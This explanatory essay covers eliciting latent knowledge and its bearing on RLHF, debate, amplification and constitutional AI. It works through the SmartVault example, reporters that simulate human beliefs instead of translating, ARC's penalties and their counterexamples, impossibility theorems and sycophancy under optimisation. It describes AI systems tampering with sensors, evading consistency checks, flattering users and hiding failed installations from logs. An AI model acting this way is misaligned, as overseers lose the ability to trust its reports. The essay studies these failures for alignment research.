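# Why eliciting what a model knows matters to RLHF, debate, amplification and constitutional AI

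## The four training methods and what it means for a model to know something

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a capable AI model to report honestly what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot see. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The name and the standard illustration come from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They described ELK as an open problem that they thought central to aligning powerful machine-learning systems, and ARC said the same when it announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*.

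If ELK is central, it should matter to the methods that developers and researchers use or propose for making AI systems behave well. Four of the best known are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), amplification, debate and constitutional AI. All four rely on a person or an AI to judge a model's outputs, and a capable model may know things that its judges do not.

### The SmartVault

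Suppose a developer builds an AI to guard a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, whose sensors, locks and other moving parts can work together in ways too intricate for a person to operate. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search then goes through candidate plans and executes the one whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

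People can follow some of these plans step by step, but many are far too complicated, so people rate those from the footage alone. A plan that swaps the diamond for a replica, or feeds the camera a false picture, produces footage just as reassuring as a plan that stops the thief, so the search does not distinguish between them.

More cameras would help, and so would a guard who walks in and looks. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but refuse to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor at once. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. They also dislike the prospect of a developer having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system meant to guard it.

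Yet the predictor seems to contain the information that people lack. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond while the screen still shows it, the predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast that footage correctly, because without tampering the camera would show an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues spell this out for a predictor that uses a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. If such a predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must show up in the probabilities it computes for the other variables.

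This argument infers knowledge from accuracy, so it is only as strong as the predictor's accuracy. A predictor that had seen a thousand quiet nights and always predicted another would also predict footage of a diamond, but we shouldn't credit it with knowing about the thief. The argument needs a predictor that predicts the footage accurately across many unfamiliar plans, including those where a working camera would have shown something else.

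With such a predictor, the evaluators (whoever judges the outputs during training) would like to simply ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They could then discard any plan for which the answer was "no" without understanding how the trick worked. ARC's starting idea is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation, and to train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. The reporter might be a direct translator, which answers based on the predictor's model of the world. But it might also be a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the footage, and so says the diamond is still there when the video has been doctored to show it.

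### RLHF, amplification, debate and constitutional AI

The vault predicts video, whereas RLHF and its relatives mostly train language models. The difference matters less than it seems. Christiano and colleagues say that the problem carries over almost word for word to any system that gradient descent has trained and that has picked up knowledge useful for its task. (Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, the number that measures how badly it is doing.)

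RLHF turns people's preferences into a score and trains a model to raise it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this method turned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine model responses to the same prompt. A separate reward model learned from these rankings to score responses, so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a contractor would prefer one response to the other. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. The contractors are the evaluators, though the reward model stands in for them during most of the training.

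Amplification is for questions whose answers a person cannot produce, or even grade, alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person H breaks a question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model X, and composes an answer from the replies. The combined team is written Amplify^H(X), and X learns to predict its answers. As X improves, the team that teaches it improves too. There is no outside grader, and what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the replies. The first tests used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-coded program playing the part of H.

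In debate, two AI agents each give an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The agents train by playing against copies of themselves, each trying to maximise its own chance of winning. The method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

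In constitutional AI, a model does much of the judging. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful outputs. Their "constitution" was a list of roughly ten principles in plain language. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content, then criticised its answers using a principle and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. Next, they had a model choose the better of two responses according to a principle. They trained a preference model on these choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, and then used reinforcement learning much as in RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) places the method among those that change the source of the preference labels but not the optimisation objective.

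Paul Christiano co-authored the InstructGPT, amplification and debate papers as well as the ELK report, so one of the people claiming that these methods need ELK also helped develop them.

### What counts as knowing

Models build up latent knowledge because it helps them do the task they are trained on. A model that predicts the next frame of a video may work out the positions and velocities of the objects in it because they help it predict the frame, even though it isn't asked to output them. This example is Christiano's, from the abstract of a talk that Gerlach announced in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

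Going from such examples to a definition is hard, and some people doubt that models have beliefs at all. ARC gives no formal definition and doesn't expect to have one before the problem is solved. Instead, it has informal criteria for showing that a proposed training method fails. A critic describes a case in which the model gives answer A although it "knew" that another answer A′ was better, and Christiano and colleagues list the features that would make such a case convincing.

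Suppose evaluators ask a model whether anyone has tampered with a vault's camera, and the model answers "no" when the better answer is "yes".

- The question has to be plainly about something in the outside world, and to have been equally plain in the training examples.
- The two answers have to be far apart. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap must be large compared with the uncertainty about it.
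- Tampering must have observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The model must understand how people talk about tampering, well enough to answer correctly in cases where people could tell for themselves and where a correct answer would lower its loss.

The other criteria are about how the model uses the fact. Whether someone has tampered must affect which outputs achieve a low loss. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track the tampering, and this tracking must be part of why the loss is low. The predictor that always forecasts a quiet night fails here because nothing in it varies with what the thief does.

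Finally, the feature must be in use in the case under discussion. The model's output has to score much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than in some alternative world where A was the better answer. Christiano and colleagues don't say which alternative world to use, and the choice matters. If the thief escapes past a working camera in the alternative world, the forecast of a diamond on screen scores badly there, as the criterion requires. But if no thief came, the camera would show the diamond anyway and the forecast would score equally well. It takes some judgement to see that the escape is the relevant comparison for tampering.

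ARC accepts this reliance on judgement. Its criteria are not necessary conditions for knowledge, and a case could meet them all and still leave people unconvinced that the model really knew. ARC's defence is that a more precise definition would have changed nothing, because every training method that Christiano and colleagues had examined by 2021 failed in some imagined case where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew. That seems fair for research that looks for failures in imagined cases. It is less helpful to someone studying a real network, since ARC admits that it doesn't know how to test whether the criteria hold in an arbitrary situation.

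For any architecture, loss function and training procedure, a solution to ELK produces a modified model that does the original task about as well and in similar time, takes a similar amount of computation to train, and can also answer questions in ordinary language. Above all, the model must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. The limits on time and computation are meant to keep the method competitive, so that developers give up little by using it.

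### Plain questions only

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) restricts the problem further, to what it calls "narrow" elicitation. The questions must already mean something to the person asking, and the right answer must be unambiguous to anyone who understands the situation. When ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies, it described the goal as getting honest answers to "straightforward" questions whose right answer the model knows. It assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them.

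Suppose an AI describes the world as fundamental fields in constant flux, with no objects in it, and someone asks whether this is the same chair they sat on a minute ago. Ordinarily the AI should say yes, even though its own description contains no chairs, because "same chair" is how people explain why the thing looks as it did. But if someone had swapped in a matching replacement at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair had been there all along. Christiano and colleagues set aside the metaphysics of identity and focus on whether things look normal for the usual reasons or because someone deliberately made them look that way.

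The same approach accepts some ordinary explanations even when the real cause is strange. If tiny machines in Bob's neurons cause him to say "7" when a friend asks for a random number, "randomness" is an acceptable explanation, because people have no better account of how anyone picks a number. But if the machines have replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and they make him say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, it is wrong to explain his answer by saying he learned it in school.

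Ontology mismatch, where a model represents the world in concepts that don't match human ones, makes it harder to judge whether the model has answered correctly. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows about viruses but whose overseers blame flu on miasma, or bad air. When ten guests at a party fall ill, the AI may reasonably say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern the overseers call miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests one by one, "miasma" would be the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues would not accept this case as proof that a method fails, though, because the overseers' idea of miasma is too vague to settle what a correct answer would be. Even so, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

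Christiano and colleagues settle for narrow elicitation because they think securing a good future is like keeping a diamond safe. If AI systems can keep people alive, well and free to think, people can work out the harder questions later, and if it becomes debatable whether somebody is alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong. Narrow elicitation would still miss some dangers. For example, it would not flag an advertisement chosen with superhuman skill that might change a viewer's values over five years without any step looking wrong. They sketch a separate defence against this kind of manipulation but describe it as far from worked out.

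### Honesty, truth and capability

An answer is honest if it matches what the model believes, and truthful if it matches the facts. A vault predictor that has misread the thief's plan may honestly report that the diamond is safe when it isn't, and a model that states the opposite of what it believes will sometimes be right by accident. ELK aims for honesty and doesn't address a model's ignorance, so even a perfect reporter would pass on a mistaken predictor's errors.

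In practice, truthfulness is much easier to measure than honesty. Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be honest, but checking that would have meant comparing its outputs with its "belief" about the correct output, which they couldn't do because "the model is a big black box". They measured truthfulness instead. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should use only information in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. This is a real improvement for users, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining fabrications the model had, in ARC's sense, the means to recognise as false.

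In AI research, "elicitation" also commonly means getting a model to perform at its best. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this too, to make their comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT fair. Two of them held a contest, spending an hour each looking for text to place before a prompt so that GPT-3 would follow instructions better. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time once GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The contest was scored by the reward model, which had learned from people's rankings. The SmartVault's evaluators have no comparable way to score answers to the question they care about, because they can't tell a true "yes, the diamond is there" from a false one.

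## The argument for dependence, and why correct training answers do not ensure honesty

According to the argument for dependence, RLHF, amplification, debate and constitutional AI will all put their evaluators in the same position as the SmartVault's. As a list of premises, it runs:

1. Each method trains a model towards outputs that an evaluator approves of.
2. Approval tracks the truth only where the evaluator can tell what is true.
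3. Capable models will reach cases where the evaluator cannot tell but the model knows.
4. In those cases training rewards whatever looks right to the evaluator, unless something brings the model's knowledge to bear on the judgement.

So each method needs a way to draw on what the model knows, or it takes on the evaluator's errors.

"Approval" only loosely describes what happens in amplification. The model learns to copy answers that a person has composed, so the person's errors directly become part of the training target.

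The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that the model knows something the evaluator doesn't. Elicitation can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The premise is also a forecast. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another.

The harm from learning an evaluator's errors depends on what the system does with them. A model that repeats its raters' misconceptions when summarising articles is slightly less useful. A system that searches thousands of plans for the one its evaluator rates highest is more dangerous, because the search will tend to find plans that the evaluator misjudges.

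Developers could also avoid the conclusion by not building systems that choose plans people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but they worry that such systems will work so well that somebody will have strong reasons to build one. That is a claim about incentives, and a reader who expects firm regulation could reject it without disputing any of the premises.

### Three meanings of "depends on"

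People who say a method depends on ELK may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

They may mean that elicitation is a prerequisite, so that the method can't work until someone has solved ELK. Christiano and colleagues sketch a debate of this kind, in which each debater ultimately supports its predictions by questioning a separate model. If that model answers dishonestly, the debaters have no reliable support for their predictions.

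People who say an alignment method depends on elicitation may mean that the two share a weakness. A model trained with RLHF and a naively trained reporter both learn from people who can't see everything that matters, so both can learn to say what those people would believe. In that case, progress on one problem might help with the other, but neither has to be solved first.

Or they may mean that elicitation is the difficulty that remains when everything else in the method works as hoped. Christiano and colleagues make this claim about debate and amplification. They suppose that these methods produce AI assistants that do science and describe their results as honestly as they can. Even then, they think a vault's predictor could know things that the assistants would not find out with a similar amount of computation. Christiano had already spent some time looking for obstacles to both methods,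 and he thought the most severe ones arose even in this optimistic case.

A successful debate experiment with today's models would be evidence against the prerequisite claim, but it would provide almost none against the remaining-difficulty claim, which concerns models that have become more capable than their assistants.

### Two reporters with the same score

Even if the fourth premise holds, people may not need to judge the hard cases. Developers could train a model only on questions that people can answer, and it might keep answering honestly when the questions get harder.

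Christiano and colleagues first consider training the reporter on people's answers to questions about a weak AI operating the vault. People can follow everything this AI does, and when it tampers with a sensor, it does so clumsily enough for anyone to notice. The plan looks reasonable at first because translating the predictor's understanding into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

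"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" explores what else the reporter might learn by supposing that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, but with different variables. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching value. If the predictor's net puts the diamond in the robber's pack, the direct translator answers "inside a robber's pack", whatever the screen shows.

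The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's net. It works out what a person would conclude from the earlier footage, the vault's actions and the predicted footage. While a weak AI runs the vault, that conclusion is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers. Their answers differ when a stronger AI finds a plan whose footage misleads people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

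Suppose people label 1,000 questions correctly, and a reporter earns a point for each answer that matches the label. The direct translator and the human simulator both score 1,000. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) likens the outcome of training to a coin toss, because the data favours neither. This may overstate the uncertainty, since gradient descent has an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some rules over others that fit the data equally well, and this bias might strongly favour honesty. But Christiano and colleagues couldn't say which reporter it favours, and they couldn't find out by collecting more correct labels of the same kind.

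Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong in a predictable way. Perhaps the camera has a blind corner, and people say the diamond is safe whenever a thief makes the switch there. The direct translator reports those thefts and scores 980. The human simulator repeats the mistake and scores 1,000. Training now favors the simulator, which is the wrong reporter, even though 98 percent of the labels are correct.

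This happens only if the errors are predictable. If tired raters press the wrong button at random, the simulator can't predict which 20 answers they will get wrong, so it loses about 20 points as well.

Careful raters can still give the simulator an advantage through their choice of words. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a reporter that must match a person's exact phrasing needs a good model of how that person thinks. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a proposed remedy, which is to penalise an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. Christiano and colleagues adopt a version of this rule, which solves the phrasing problem but does not correct the 20 confident mistakes.

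They suggest other measures for those mistakes. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could then decline to label the doubtful cases. Developers could also find and recheck the few labels that most affect how the reporter answers hard questions. A learner that needs less data would help too, because if 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 may leave no errors among them.

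Some alignment researchers, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, have treated such errors as the main obstacle. Christiano and colleagues think the tie is the deeper problem, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose training minimises

average loss + λ × R,

where R is a penalty on some feature of the reporter and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same loss, so the one with the smaller R wins. With 20 predictable errors in 1,000, the simulator's average loss is lower by 0.02, and the direct translator wins only if its advantage in λ × R is greater than that. A penalty that reliably favours the translator therefore gives developers some room for bad labels. Perfect labels without such a penalty leave the two reporters level.

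### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for such a penalty by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder then describes the reporter that training should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may object that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would favour the good reporter. The breaker needs a new story if the objection succeeds; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

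One plausible failure is enough to reject a strategy, however unlikely that failure is. This standard suits people who want a method that will work for any future model, and it is quick to apply, since they can try out many ideas in the time one experiment would take. But a rejected strategy might still work well on every network that anyone ever trains.

In one round, the builder tries to improve the training data by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator labels the episodes, so the labels are right even when the observers are wrong. Say the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover, and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who happens to think of three other flaws notices nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

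The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a person who checks for all 100 flaws. Its answers match the operator's labels throughout training. But if the vault's AI later corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows, checking every flaw a human could think of won't reveal the corruption, and the reporter will answer that the diamond is safe. AI assistants could teach the operator more, but the breaker could then propose a reporter that imitates a person with those assistants.

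### ARC's penalties and their counterexamples

Since each improvement in the data produced a better simulator, Christiano and colleagues turned to penalties on how a reporter arrives at its answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers penalising complexity. A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only needs to know how a few human concepts appear in the predictor, so the translator should be simpler when the predictor is small. But the translator's size grows with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the human model. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, or as fields underlying the atoms, then "there is a diamond on the pedestal" may correspond to a very complicated function of its variables. At some point, simulating the human becomes simpler than translating.

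They make this precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The imagined humans in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The predictor tracks individual cells. To translate a question about an object, a reporter must store the object's exact pattern of cells, so the reporter's complexity grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The rules of thumb humans use to predict the object's movements grow more slowly. For large enough objects, a reporter that simulates the humans is therefore simpler than one that translates.

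A penalty on computation time rests on a similar intuition, that the translator only looks up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator must redo a person's reasoning for every question. The breaker proposes a predictor with 10 trillion variables, where even a lookup may involve consulting a great many of them. If the training questions are easy for people to reason about, the simulator's work stays the same however large the predictor gets. Harder questions would make the simulator do more work, but they help only if the translator can still answer them. A question that depends on an encrypted message, for instance, could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues found this penalty more promising than the one on complexity, and they did not rule out a dataset that would make it work.

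Another penalty is based on the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that relies on the footage is suspect. For example, a robber might put a fake picture in front of the camera and take the diamond, and the picture might later tear. An honest reporter can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, but a simulator also needs the predictor to work out the tear, because that determines whether people will find out. Penalising reporters for all the computation behind the variables they use should therefore favour honesty.

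The breaker changes the order of events so that the robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever discover the theft. Once the tampering is complete, the predictor has not yet determined whether the robber will take the diamond, but people are certain to believe it is safe. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it establishes either what is true or what people will believe. Here it establishes the belief first, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

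Another idea is to penalise reporters that work equally well with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a Chinese translator you suspect of bluffing by playing a recording in Klingon, which would baffle an honest translator but not stop a bluffer. Similarly, a direct translator relies on the details of one predictor, so it should produce nonsense when attached to another. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that memorises what the correct predictor looks like, simulates a human when attached to it, and produces nonsense when attached to any other. Memorising is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a model built from a few physical laws might.

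The last of these penalties targets inconsistency between answers. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the vault usually has a 1 percent chance of stopping a thief and a 1 percent chance of faking the footage. Some plans share an innocuous-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, and the predictor has learned that this feature raises the chance of tampering to 49 percent. People notice the feature but see no significance in it, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1 percent.

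For plans with this feature, the predicted footage shows a diamond about half the time. A person who sees the diamond thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, because each seemed to have a 1 percent chance. Averaged over these plans, the human simulator gives tampering and a successful defence probabilities of about 25 percent each, and almost never has both happening. Independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 percent of the time. The direct translator gives tampering 49 percent and a successful defence 1 percent, with both happening about 0.5 percent of the time, as expected for independent events. An evaluator could therefore catch the simulator by looking for pairs of events that coincide unusually rarely in its answers without a good reason.

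In reply, the breaker describes a reporter that looks for these telltale patterns itself and adjusts its answers to remove them. This requires identifying where people's expectations go wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation, but a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human model has size N and the predictor a trillion times N, a model of size 2N could expose enough human errors while adding negligible computation. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and they think some consistency check might still make honesty the policy that requires less computation.

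The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related suggestion. In its example, two worlds produce identical footage, but the diamond is on the pedestal in only one of them. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, while a direct translator answers differently, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But answers can vary for reasons unrelated to the diamond. People can check only the cases they understand, and in the others a simulator could earn the reward by inventing details.

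The counterexamples show that each penalty could fail for some predictor, not that training usually produces a simulator. Several of them need a predictor vastly larger than the human model. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. If the team had unexpectedly been given a powerful AI, they would have trained many reporters with different penalties and treated a plan as suspect if any reporter warned of tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm a person would not have raised is probably not simulating a person. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

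### The 2026 impossibility theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states mathematically the central part of the verbal dispute between the builder and the breaker.

They use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. Some variables describe the world, some are decisions, and some are the scores that training is meant to raise. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report with three measurements, such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Arrows run from the question and the measurements to the AI's answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody records it, so developers cannot use it to reward answers and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

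In this setting, an AI can know more than its developers either by observing more than they do or by making better use of the same observations. For example, a drone and its operator might receive the same laser measurements of a room, but only the drone can work out the shapes of the objects in it.

The definition of honesty refers to the AI's own model of the world. Let Y be the variable the question is about. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

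Pr(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes),

where the probabilities come from the AI's model. An honest answer is thus the AI's best guess. A football referee who follows linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time will occasionally make a wrong call honestly. So will a referee who wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules them when they are right. The definition says nothing about confidence. An AI that gives sunshine a probability of 51 percent and rain 49 percent can honestly answer "sunshine" without mentioning its doubts.

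In this framework, an agent is a rule that specifies how to behave in every possible set of circumstances, including ones that never came up in training. For example, if the wind gauge jams and always reads zero, the agent may need a different way of answering questions about wind. An agent is robustly capable if it achieves the highest expected score in all circumstances. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent that observes enough to settle a question will answer honestly if and only if it answers truthfully. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, if developers could always recognise a true answer.

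The two main theorems are about evaluators who can only make a best guess at the correct answer from what they observe. The evaluator gives the agent a point if the agent's answer matches that guess. Because the evaluator could be a contractor, a debate judge or another model, Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" instead of "human simulator".

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, as with the 20 bad labels. The agent earns the point by matching the verdict, so its best policy is to give the most likely one. A robustly capable agent follows that policy even though its accurate model of the world leads it to believe something else.

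The theorem is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest only if all its answers are honest, so a single copied mistake disqualifies it. An agent that repeated the 20 errors and answered honestly everywhere else would also get a perfect score in training. Whether it simulated the evaluator on new questions would depend on how it generalised. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing except its score, which would not be true of a vault that acts on them.

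Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might label simple pieces of code correctly but miss a subtle bug that someone had planted. Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the best guess at the truth and giving the answer that the evaluator would give. The same behaviour is best for both goals throughout training, but an agent with the second goal would call the code with the planted bug correct. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that as far as the developers know it might produce any agent that does perfectly in training, then it might produce the agent with the second goal.

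So the word "may" matters in Theorem 5.2. If the labels contain learnable mistakes, a perfect score requires at least some dishonest answers, whereas perfect labels still allow an honest agent but don't guarantee that developers will get one. The theorem doesn't quantify the risk, and it would still apply to a strategy that produced honest agents 999 times in 1,000.

### What the theorems leave open

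The condition of Theorem 5.2 already contains much of its conclusion. If a strategy might produce any agent with a perfect training score, and an evaluation simulator has a perfect score, then the strategy might produce a simulator. Friedl and colleagues add a proof that the simulator does get that score. They also state exactly what a solution must provide, which is a reason why training would pick the honest agent from among those that score equally well.

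Each of ARC's penalties is an attempt to supply that reason, and a successful one would put a strategy outside the theorem's scope. An inductive bias that favoured honesty would do the same, and people rely on such a bias when they hope that honesty will generalise without special help. The abstract is worded more broadly, and rules out any strategy that is based only on an agent's behaviour and is certain to produce an honest agent. But two strategies can evaluate behaviour in the same way and still tend to produce different agents, for instance because they train different architectures. The theorem does not show that such tendencies are weak, or that they favour dishonest agents.

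If developers could read an AI's beliefs from its internal computation as well as observe its behaviour, they could also reward answers that match those beliefs. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on this, but developers would still face the choice between the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues point out that a researcher looking for the part of a network that represents "there is a diamond" might find the part that represents "a human thinks there is a diamond". The researcher would then need a way to tell the two parts apart, perhaps from how each relates to the rest of the network.

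Both theorems assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them, so they don't cover ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in your model of the world.

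## RLHF and the limits of what evaluators can see

The comparisons used in RLHF record which response people prefer, and people don't always prefer the accurate one. If an evaluator misses something while comparing responses, later training steps can't recover it, because these choices are their only source of information about quality.

### From comparisons to a policy

Suppose a user asks an AI to summarise a 60-page contract. Response A correctly gives the notice period as 90 days, which appears only in a footnote on page 41. Response B gives it as 30 days but is better written. An evaluator who has only skimmed the contract prefers B.

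The reward model turns many such choices into scores. The log-odds rule that it uses, named after Bradley and Terry, is

Pr(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A)))).

Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. If 88 percent of contractors miss the footnote and choose B, the best-fitting scores put B two points ahead. The scores would be the same if B were the accurate summary and 12 percent of contractors had pressed the wrong button.

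Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximising

average r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π_base the policy before this step. KL measures how far the two policies differ, and β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β lets the policy move further in pursuit of a high score. The ideal solution is

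π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)).

So training multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its score. Suppose the model has taken in the footnote and gave response A four times as often as B before this step. B scores two points higher, so with β = 1 its odds relative to A rise by a factor of about 7.4. If these are the only two responses, the model now gives B, with the wrong notice period, 65 percent of the time. It may still represent the right notice period internally, but training has made it less likely to give it.

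Elicitation could help at the comparison stage. If the contractor could ask the model whether anything in the contract contradicts response B, and get an honest answer, the choice would change, and so would the scores.

### How optimisation finds the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose the SmartVault's search considers 1,000 plans. Ten would protect the diamond, and people rate each of them 9 out of 10. One would swap the diamond for a replica so convincing that people rate the plan 10. The other 989 are visibly poor, and people rate them 5.

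The ratings are wrong about only one of the 1,000 plans, but the search executes that one. An audit of 50 plans drawn at random would have only a 5 percent chance of including it. Most rating errors would do no harm here. If people had mistakenly given one of the poor plans an 8, the search would still not have chosen it. But when an error moves a bad plan to the top of the ranking, the search executes that plan.

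The KL term in RLHF penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting distribution, so the policy doesn't simply take the highest-scoring option. We can see how much this helps by applying the formula above to a policy that starts out equally likely to choose any of the 1,000 plans, using the ratings as scores.

| Pressure β | Average rating | Chance of a plan that protects the diamond | Chance of the replica plan |
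|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 6.7 | 32% | 9% |
| 2 | 9.3 | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 9.9 | 6% | 94% |

Some optimisation is much better than none. But as β goes from 2 to 5, the average rating keeps rising while the chance that the diamond is safe falls from 56 percent to 6 percent. A developer who tracks only the ratings would see steady improvement.

Shapira and colleagues prove similar results for "best-of-N" selection, in which a model produces N responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The program selects a replica plan whenever the responses include one. If one plan in every thousand is a replica plan, this happens about 1 percent of the time with 10 responses and 63 percent of the time with 1,000.

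Their main concern is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They prove that a little optimisation increases sycophancy if responses that agree with the user score higher on average than responses that correct the user. Under stronger optimisation, a few flattering responses with very high scores can dominate even when corrections score higher on average. In their experiments, score gaps in favour of agreement were common, and these gaps shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

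The shift is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's original chance of agreeing with the user. That product is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1 percent of the time, so the shift toward sycophancy is small if the model already contradicts the user almost every time. Knowing the right answer protects a model in this way only if the model already tends to state it.

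Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising. Developers need to know which bias they are correcting to use such a penalty, so they could not write a similar one for the replica plan without knowing that the replica exists.

### When the evaluator sees only the log

Earlier proofs about RLHF assumed that evaluators see everything that happens. Under that assumption, if evaluators' choices follow the preference formula, enough comparisons reveal the value of every possible course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that evaluators see everything.

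Lang and colleagues write s for what actually happens, G(s) for its true value and o for what the evaluator observes. After seeing o, the evaluator forms a belief about what may have happened and judges by the average of G under that belief. Standard RLHF treats this estimate, which they call G_obs(s), as the true value of s. The best policy under standard RLHF is therefore the one with the highest average G_obs, which means the one whose results look best to the evaluator.

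In the running example, an AI agent installs software, and the evaluator reads a log of its commands. The agent may try to install CUDA, a package for programming graphics chips, and can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing, just as it would if the agent had never tried.

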